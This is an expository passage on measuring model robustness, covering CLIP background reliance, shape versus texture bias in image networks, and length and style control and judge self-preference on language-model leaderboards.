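Over all six versions of *Spawrious*, ordinary training averaged 63.1% and the best specialised method 71.9%. This gap supports the argument about misspecification, because specialised methods had shown little advantage on DomainBed. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the DomainBed result to too few training domains (separate sources of training data). The *Spawrious* result suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, since some methods gained with only two training domains. But invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for this problem, averaged 60.6%, less than ordinary training.

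Clinical data provide less support for specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that these methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the researchers made the spurious correlation extreme and then reversed it. In that case, ordinary training did worse than chance, but the specialised methods still did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

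### Finding the cause of a failure

A fall in accuracy shows that the model fails under this shift, but not which feature caused the failure. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on programs that detect fake speech, notes that a change in recording conditions can make almost any model worse, even one that learned the right features. When the cough models that Zhang and colleagues tested did badly on other datasets, the phones, patients and background noise had all changed together.

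A good result is also ambiguous. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that switches to a shortcut once the shortcut's signal in training is stronger than that of a noisy but stable feature. If the shortcut is weaker in the new data, the classifier makes more errors than it needs to, and if the shortcut is reversed, most of its answers are wrong. If the shortcut is just as strong in the new data, the score will not reveal the switch.

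The tester can narrow down the cause by scoring the new data in groups. Suppose two models both score 70% on cows from a foggy farm, where half the cows stand on grass and half on sand. One scores 70% on each half, so the fog is a more likely cause than the background. The other scores 95% on grass and 45% on sand, which suggests the background is the cause. But the cows on sand might also be further from the camera. To separate the two explanations, the tester would have to compare photographs taken at similar distances or edit the background.

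## What changed when backgrounds, shapes and textures were controlled in tests of image models?

Researchers have had to revise two well-known conclusions about image models after later tests controlled features that earlier tests had not. One was that CLIP relies less on spurious correlations than models trained on ImageNet. The other was that image networks recognise objects by texture more than by shape.

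CLIP models learn from captioned web images. To classify a photograph, a CLIP model compares it with a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the label whose caption fits best. ImageNet models learn from photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. CLIP models lost much less accuracy than ImageNet models on altered versions of the ImageNet test, which seemed to show that the CLIP models had learned fewer shortcuts.

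Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, doubted that earlier tests had shown CLIP models to be robust to spurious features. Researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and CLIP's training data from the web may have included some of the test pictures.

### Polar bears on snow and on grass

They built a new test, CounterAnimal, as follows:

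1. Collect the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and discard any that are mislabelled, damaged or unclear.
2. Label each background by hand as water, snow, grass, sky or one of ten other types.
3. Measure how often one CLIP model recognises the animal on each background, with all 1,000 ImageNet categories as possible answers.
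4. Keep the animals for which accuracy varies by more than 5 points. The background with the highest accuracy supplies the "easy" photographs, and the one with the lowest supplies the "hard" ones.

The final dataset had 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. It recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky and 41.84% in trees.

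Every other CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard photographs, and ImageNet models generally lost less, which reversed the ranking from the earlier tests. For example, with the ViT-B/16 network design, the ImageNet version's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.0%, and that of OpenAI's CLIP version fell from 73.1% to 56.6%.

There is some direct evidence that the backgrounds matter. Wang and colleagues retrieved the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images of the kind CLIP models learn from. The easy background was more common than the hard one in 36 of the 44 cases they list. For example, they counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass.

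### Groups based on one model's errors

CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP because its groups are based on a CLIP model's errors. Chance alone would make some backgrounds look "hard". If a model recognised an animal 70% of the time on each of two backgrounds, with 150 photographs per background, the measured accuracies would still differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. The average gap in those cases would be about 8 points. Most of the CLIP models' accuracy losses were larger than that, so chance explains only a small part of them.

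The bigger problem is that the backgrounds that mislead CLIP models can differ from those that mislead ImageNet models, so a test built from one model's errors will miss many of the other's. Wang and colleagues showed this in an appendix, where they repeated the procedure with an ImageNet model's errors and called the result CounterAnimal-I. For brambling, a small finch, the hard background changed from sky to water. The table shows how many points of accuracy each ViT-B/16 model lost between the easy and hard groups.

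| Training data | Groups based on a CLIP model's errors | Groups based on an ImageNet model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP, DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| CLIP, DFN-2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |

The ImageNet model lost less accuracy than all five CLIP models on the original groups, but more than four of them on the new groups. The ranking therefore depends largely on which models' errors are used to define the test.

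However, the CLIP models' losses barely changed, except for the LAION-2B model's. Averaging the two columns, a crude way to cancel the tilt, gives 14.2 points for the ImageNet model and 17.3 for the CLIP models. That slightly favours ImageNet training, but the ImageNet model also had the advantage of training on exactly these 1,000 categories.

Comparing CLIP models with ImageNet models also leaves the cause of any difference unclear, because the two groups differ in both training method and training data. To separate these causes, the researchers further trained pretrained CLIP models on pictures of nine kinds of object, each usually shown against its own background colour. They trained some copies with CLIP's method of matching pictures to captions and others with ordinary training on labels. They then tested the models on pictures of the objects against other background colours.

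With the ViT-B/16 design, changing the colour lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 21.0% for the copy trained on captions that named only the object, and from 94.8% to 1.3% for the copy trained on labels. Accuracy fell to 1.7% when the captions also named the colour. With ResNet50, the label-trained copy did slightly better than both caption-trained ones, but all three scored below 6%. CLIP's training method therefore did not reliably prevent dependence on colour. Before this extra training, changing the colour had lowered the CLIP models' accuracy by less than 2 points, so the new data had created the dependence.

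The make-up of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. In the table, the two CLIP models with the smallest losses on the original groups were trained on DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, which are strictly filtered datasets. Training on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, reduced the loss by only a point.

### Did the background cause the errors?

CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that flamingos in the two groups are often in different poses. The easy background for flamingos is water and the hard one is sky, so the hard group presumably has more birds in flight. Pose is then a confounder, because CLIP might be worse at recognising flying flamingos against any background.

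They tried to find the cause of each error by looking at which part of the photograph had led to the wrong answer:

1. A CLIP model divides the photograph into small patches. Group the patches that the model represents in similar ways, so that the bird might form one group and the water another.
2. Stop the model from using one group at a time, and record how much the match between the photograph and the predicted label weakens.
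3. Use a separate program to outline the animal. If the most influential regions lie mainly outside the outline, count the error as background-driven.
4. For other errors, ask GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct categories look alike.

The CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to background reliance, and 60.4% overall to confusion between similar-looking species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. These last three figures must be shares of the errors, not of the photographs, because 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either group.

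Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point difference accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the groups.

The method can miss an important kind of background effect, so this result may not mean that CounterAnimal has little to do with backgrounds. Suppose a model is shown a polar bear. The animal itself adds 5 points to the score for "polar bear" and 6 to the score for "brown bear", and snow adds 2 more to "polar bear". The model then chooses "polar bear" by 7 to 6 on snow, but "brown bear" by 6 to 5 on grass. The method would count the error on grass as confusion between similar species, because the evidence for "brown bear" comes entirely from the animal, even though a snowy background would have prevented the error.

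The 6–7% figures therefore describe where the evidence for the wrong answers was. A tester has to put the same animal on different backgrounds to find out how many answers the background changed.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues did this in a second dataset, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 categories, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives. An image-editing model, Emu2, placed each object against 20 backgrounds, such as a beach or a kitchen, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 further versions of each picture, which brought the total to 396,000. Four changed the object's size, two changed the viewpoint, and the others flipped, rotated, shifted or cropped it.

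OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP was 23.78 points less accurate on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all in three categories and by more than 50 points in three others. Some of the average loss may come from flaws in the editing, since the original photographs were not edited with Emu2. Having Emu2 redraw each object on its usual background would provide a baseline for measuring how much of the loss comes from editing.

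They tested 18 CLIP variants, including models from the closely related SigLIP family. Five of the 18 are shown here. Each figure for background-driven errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the method attributes to the background.

| Model | Accuracy: new background | Accuracy: viewpoint also changed | Accuracy: size also changed | Background-driven errors, as a share of pictures, in the same order |
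|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B (378 pixels) | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 5.5%, 10.6%, 18.5% |
| ViT-SO-SigLIP2, WebLI | 63.3% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 9.3%, 17.8%, 26.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 10.4%, 16.4%, 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 6.3%, 11.4%, 22.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 7.5%, 12.4%, 25.4% |

Changing the viewpoint or the size reduced every model's accuracy far more than flipping the picture horizontally or shifting the object did. The models' ranking by accuracy changed only modestly. The DFN-5B model in the first row was the most accurate of the 18 under every kind of change, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was the least accurate.

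The two DataComp models differed by only 0.1 points in accuracy on pictures with new backgrounds, but one made background-driven errors on 10.4% of pictures and the other on 6.3%. The model with more of these errors divides images into larger patches, which may blur small objects into their surroundings.

Changing the viewpoint sharply increased the number of errors, while the share driven by the background hardly changed. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to 12.4% of all pictures, but their share of errors rose only from 15.6% to 16.8%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the nearly constant share that changing the viewpoint reduces accuracy without increasing reliance on the background. Changing the object's size also changes how much of the picture the background fills, so those tests don't isolate the effect of size.

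COVAR is better suited than CounterAnimal to comparing CLIP models with each other, because its backgrounds were chosen without using any model's errors. It doesn't settle the original dispute, because none of the 18 variants was an ordinary ImageNet model.

### An aeroplane with the texture of a clock

The dispute over texture began in 2019, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in the texture of a clock. People mostly classified the images by shape, while four networks tended to classify them by texture, as Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring regions of an image, are biased towards texture.

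Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list several problems with this test:

- The "texture" often included colours and recognisable pieces of the second object's outline.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than there was of the shape.
- People answered by clicking on small icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

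Their main objection is that preferring one cue to another is different from needing it. Consider two hypothetical models that add up points for an object's shape and its texture:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the right shape | 3 | 4 |
| Points from the right texture | 4 | 3 |
| Points needed to recognise an object | 2 | 5 |
| Ordinary photograph | 7 points, recognised | 7 points, recognised |
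| Aeroplane shape with clock texture | Clock scores higher | Aeroplane scores higher |
| Aeroplane with its texture removed | 3 points, recognised | 4 points, not recognised |

A cue-conflict test would describe P as biased towards texture and Q as biased towards shape, even though Q needs texture and P can do without it. The conflict test measures which cue a model follows when the two disagree. Removing a cue measures how much the model depends on it when the rest of the picture still indicates the right answer, which is closer to causal sensitivity.

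### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each picture into a grid of 9 or 36 squares and shuffled the squares. Shuffling the larger squares broke up the overall outline, which they call global shape, and shuffling the smaller ones also broke up parts such as a wheel or an ear, which they call local shape. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that kept strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a written list.

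The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

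The basic ResNet50, a convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% when small squares of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare directly because the two edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the small squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy much further. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could cause errors by themselves.

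Comparing how people and networks respond to the same edit is safer. Under the texture filter, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet50 lost 20%. So the network did depend on texture more than people did, even if texture was not its main cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer cue-conflict test. When only an object's outer contour showed its shape, five leading networks answered by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, while people told to go by shape were right in 87%. The networks therefore chose shape somewhat more often than texture, but were far worse than people at recognising it. Reporting only the balance between the two cues would leave out the 38% of trials in which the networks recognised neither.

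Controlling the cues also changed the networks' ranking. On the original photographs, the basic ResNet50 was the most accurate of 12 networks, with 95.4% against 93.6% for CLIP. With the small squares shuffled, ResNet50 scored 26% and ranked tenth, while CLIP scored 71% and ranked first. ResNet50 may have ranked too high on the original photographs, because the researchers had mostly picked ones that another network of the same design classified with high confidence. That choice is less likely to explain the 45-point gap on the shuffled images.

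Training seems to explain much of the difference. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, but modern training raised the share of accuracy that remained after the small-square shuffle from 28% to 62%. Some of this gain may have come from training methods that blank out parts of images, which resemble the shuffle.

Kayyam (2026) still argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. The ResNet50 results are evidence against a strong version of that claim, because training alone made a large difference. A gap with people remained, of 14 points for local shape and 11 for texture, and the results don't show that training could close it completely.

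Part of the disagreement is about terminology. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that texture can be thought of as shape at a fine scale. For example, the scales on a fish are texture when you look at the whole animal, but shapes when you look at one square of the picture. A finding that networks rely on "local shape" is therefore closer to the original claim about texture than the two labels suggest.

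Whether reliance on texture is a fault depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on satellite and aerial images, reducing texture lowered its performance much more than that of networks trained on everyday photographs. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns, so a model that ignored texture would miss part of what defines them. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which can be a sign of disease in skin or blood cells.

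### When only the outline is left

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a larger comparison in *iScience*. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but removed its overall outline.

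No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people.

This is consistent with the results from removing one cue. Reducing the texture in a photograph of a cat tests whether a network needs texture, while leaving the eyes, ears and whiskers in place. A black silhouette tests whether the outline alone is enough. A network that relies on local shape would do fairly well on the reduced-texture photograph and badly on the silhouette.

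Silhouettes are also unlike most of the photographs that networks learn from, whereas people have seen shadows and road signs all their lives. Some of the networks' errors may therefore come from unfamiliarity with solid black shapes rather than an inability to use outlines. Training a network on silhouettes of some categories and testing it on silhouettes of others would help to distinguish these two causes.

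## Which rankings of language models changed when length and style were controlled?

Many leaderboards rank language models by how often a judge prefers their answers, and some models changed rank substantially when the operators controlled for answer length and formatting. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on anonymous answers, added this control in August 2024. xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from joint 6th place to 18th, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

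In each comparison, a judge sees two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one. On Chatbot Arena, the judge is the person who asked the question. On AlpacaEval, a cheaper automatic test, the judge is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The input under study here is the answer, and the output is the judge's verdict. If a judge favors long answers for their length alone, padding can raise a model's rating.

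AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions. The model being tested and a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how easily length changes this score. They asked several models either to be as concise as possible "while still providing all the necessary information" or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows each model's win rates with the detailed, standard and concise prompts, in that order.

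| Model | Original win rates | Length-controlled win rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3%, 50.0%, 22.9% | 51.6%, 50.0%, 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6%, 18.3%, 13.7% | 23.2%, 23.7%, 23.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4%, 15.7%, 9.2% | 30.3%, 25.3%, 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8%, 9.2%, 7.4% | 22.0%, 19.3%, 15.8% |

One sentence in the prompt was enough to make GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time.

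### Setting the length difference to zero

To get the length-controlled figures, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The model term is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

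φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length difference)

where φ is a number fitted separately for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of three standard deviations counts only about 31% more than a difference of one.

The last step sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate from the other two terms. Suppose a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its model term is −0.5 and φ is 0.8. Ignoring the instruction term, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the win rate is logistic(0.11), or 53%. With the length term at zero, the win rate is logistic(−0.5), or 38%.

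The 38% is a prediction of verdicts that the judge never gave, because the procedure doesn't actually shorten any answers. The prediction depends on the regression having the right form. It also depends on the model having written some answers close to the baseline's length, since otherwise the regression has to extrapolate.

These are some of the changes on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length, compared with the baseline | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained or lost |
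|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM (best of 16) | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |

Controlling for length moved Snorkel's small open model from above Claude 3 Opus to below it. Proprietary models generally gained because their answers tended to be shorter. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the idea that developers of open models had exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers, though the rankings can't show whether anyone did so on purpose.

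The number of places a model moves in a ranking is a poor guide to how much its win rate changed. Guanaco-13B, near the bottom of the ranking, dropped 12 places when its win rate fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

Length control also brought AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over the 38 models that appeared on both. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The Arena also did not yet control for style, so its ranking still reflected its voters' preferences about length. A closer match to it therefore doesn't show that the new score measures quality independently of length. More likely, GPT-4 Turbo had been giving length more weight than human voters did.

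### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model m a strength β:

P(left answer wins) = logistic(β of the left model − β of the right model)

As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, style control adds four terms inside the brackets. They cover the difference between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by

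(left − right) / (left + right)

after rescaling, so that the four coefficients can be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an advantage of one unit in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and one unit in lists raises it to 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent effect of lists was probably an effect of length.

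Five models had shared 6th place before the change. The table shows where they ended up, along with Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
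| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus before length and style were controlled, and one place below it afterward. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed tied for second. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second into a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling formatting than from controlling length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's shift depends on how it writes as well as on the coefficients, so a model that rarely uses lists or headers gains most when formatting is controlled. The formatting terms also capture part of the effect of length when length isn't in the regression.

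### What the Arena controls for now

LMSYS's project kept style control after it became a company, LMArena, and was later renamed Arena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. In 2026, Arena published its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

The search leaderboard is a partial exception. In August 2025, the operators noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they made the uncontrolled ranking the default for search while they studied the difference. That was sensible, because a style coefficient estimated on one kind of question may correct too much or too little on another.

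Arena has added other terms in the same way. One version controls for sentiment, meaning how positive an answer sounds. Since March 2026, the site has also turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The operators found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier turns were written by a model from the same company. They added a term for each effect in May 2026. The company effect had also appeared in the 2025 data, where Google's Gemini models did better when the earlier answer in the conversation came from another Gemini model.

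Some influences can be removed by design instead. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, so a famous name can't affect the result unless the voter guesses it. The site can't hide an answer's length in the same way, because voters have to read the answer.

All these versions still give each model a single strength score. Frauen and colleagues point out that real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no single scale can represent.

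### Is length part of quality?

The main objection to length control is that an answer can be longer because it includes useful information, and people who prefer it for that information aren't being misled by its length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute to length some of the votes that the explanation won.

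Suppose two models each add 200 words to every answer, one by including a worked example and the other by repeating itself. The Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, which reflects how much voters favor longer answers on average, so it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. This adjustment is too large for the first model and too small for the second.

AlpacaEval fits φ separately for each model, which has its own weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. These answers did badly when they were short and well when they were as long as the baseline's, so the regression predicted a high win rate at equal length. The real win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the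 real figure.

This was a deliberate attack, but a model not designed to game the test would produce a milder form of the same pattern if its answers were short when they had little content. A simpler method, which averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, fared worse. The same attack raised its score by 40.8 points. If a model has only a few answers in one of the two groups, those few count for half the score.

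Length is a mediator, as Dubois and colleagues describe it, because the model influences the length of its answer and the length influences the verdict. LMSYS calls length a confounder, but unlike the species in the cow test, it isn't a common cause, since it doesn't influence which model wrote an answer. Controlling for length removes the effect that passes through it and leaves the model's direct effect on the verdict, whereas the original win rate measures the total effect. The length-controlled win rate therefore measures something different and isn't a corrected version of the original.

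Arena's "steerability" score for AI agents had a related problem. It used to count only how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Suppose model X makes a mistake in 10% of turns and fixes half of them, while model Y makes a mistake in 40% and fixes three quarters. Y scores higher, 75% to 50%, but leaves 10% of its turns wrong, compared with 5% for X. The score compared models only on turns that needed correcting, but the models themselves affect which turns need correcting. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

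The uncontrolled score is not purely a measure of quality either. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one sentence in the prompt, and users can add such a sentence themselves. A comparison at equal length is more useful to someone who plans to set the length of the answers anyway. It is also better for a community whose developers tune their models to the leaderboard, because it gives them less reason to pad answers. The uncontrolled ranking is more useful to someone who will keep a model's default style and whose audience has tastes like the voters'.

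Even after length control, Claude 2.1 scored 30.3% with the detailed prompt and 18.2% with the concise one. Some of that gap may reflect the real value of detail, and some may be length bias that the regression failed to remove. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary length at random while keeping the content the same. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Another approach is to rewrite answers twice, as Reber and colleagues did with reward models.

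Neither ranking shows which model is more often correct. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Do model judges favour their own answers?

A model judge may prefer its own answers, which would distort a leaderboard, and controlling for length could not fix this. Dubois and colleagues looked at this briefly by having three models judge the same five models. They measured each of the five by its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

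| Model being judged | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Claude 3 Opus | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.5% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large | 45.5% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 34.3% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both other models above itself. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

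Some judges give every model higher scores than other judges do, so the raw figures don't measure self-preference directly. Mistral Large gave its own answers 12.8 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave them, but it also gave the other three challengers 4.1 to 9.6 points more. Allowing for that, its self-preference was about 6 points. Claude 3 Opus gave itself only 2.9 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it gave the other three 2.6 to 9.7 points less, so its self-preference was about 8.5 points. On this measure, Claude's self-preference was larger than Mistral's, although its raw figure was smaller.

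A shift of a few points would matter a great deal for models with close scores. For example, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Mistral Large scored only 2.5 points higher than the older GPT-4.

Even this calculation doesn't account for quality, since Claude may rate its own answers highly because they are good in ways that the other judges miss. A better test would use questions with checkable answers and keep only the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. If Claude chose its own answers in 60% of those pairs and other judges chose Claude's answers in 52%, the 8-point gap would be much harder to explain by quality. Style could still explain some of the gap, since a model may favor its own style.

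### Several judges with the same weakness

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, perhaps because they all favor long answers, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from such shared influences without naming the influences in advance and without human labels. Their method works roughly as follows:

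1. Collect every judge's score for every answer.
2. Work out which judges' scores still move together once the scores of all the other judges are taken into account.
3. Split this pattern into two parts. One part is a small number of direct links between particular judges. The other comes from a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
4. Decide which hidden factor is quality, and treat the rest as confounders.
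5. Estimate the quality of each answer from the judges' scores, giving more weight to judges that respond strongly to the quality factor.

CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD is for continuous scores and uses only the relations between pairs of judges. CARE-Tensor is for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once the hidden factors are known, and uses relations among all three groups.

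The fourth step is the riskiest because the scores alone don't show which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume it is the factor that produces the strongest shared variation. If every judge's scores tracked length more consistently than quality, the method would label length as quality and then remove actual quality as a confounder. They suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

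The mathematical guarantee for CARE-SVD also assumes that the hidden factors are independent. If the objection about length is right and longer answers really are better on average, then quality and length are not independent, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The method does tolerate small departures from some of its other conditions.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 judge models, none above 14 billion parameters. On each of six datasets where people had scored texts, CARE-SVD came closest to the human scores. The 26.8% reduction in error that they highlight is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, UltraFeedback. CARE's error there was 8% lower than that of the best rival method, which also did much better than the majority vote. Across the six datasets, the improvement over the best rival ranged from 3% to 25%.

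The other six tests used yes-or-no labels or preferences. On five of them, one version of CARE was the most accurate method, and on the sixth it lost narrowly to an older method called MACE (73.1% against 73.5%). The choice of version mattered, however:

| Accuracy | Simple average of the judges | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| SHP (preferences between online answers) | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
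| Summaries | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the simple average on all six, so it looks like the safer choice for this kind of data. On Chatbot Arena votes, the best method agreed with people only 58% of the time. These tests measure the accuracy of individual verdicts, and higher accuracy wouldn't necessarily change the order of the models on a leaderboard.

One experiment comes closer to measuring causal sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues used answers that another group had altered without changing their meaning, by adding either emojis and formatting or a fake citation. Judges scored each version from 1 to 10. The simple average of their scores moved by 0.51 points after the emojis and formatting were added and by 0.33 after the fake citation. CARE-SVD's combined score moved by 0.38 and 0.23, about a quarter less in each case, so most of the movement remained. Without a harmless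 paraphrase for comparison, it is unclear how much of that remaining movement was a response to the added material at all.

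## Do the most accurate forecasting models respond correctly when an input is set by the user?

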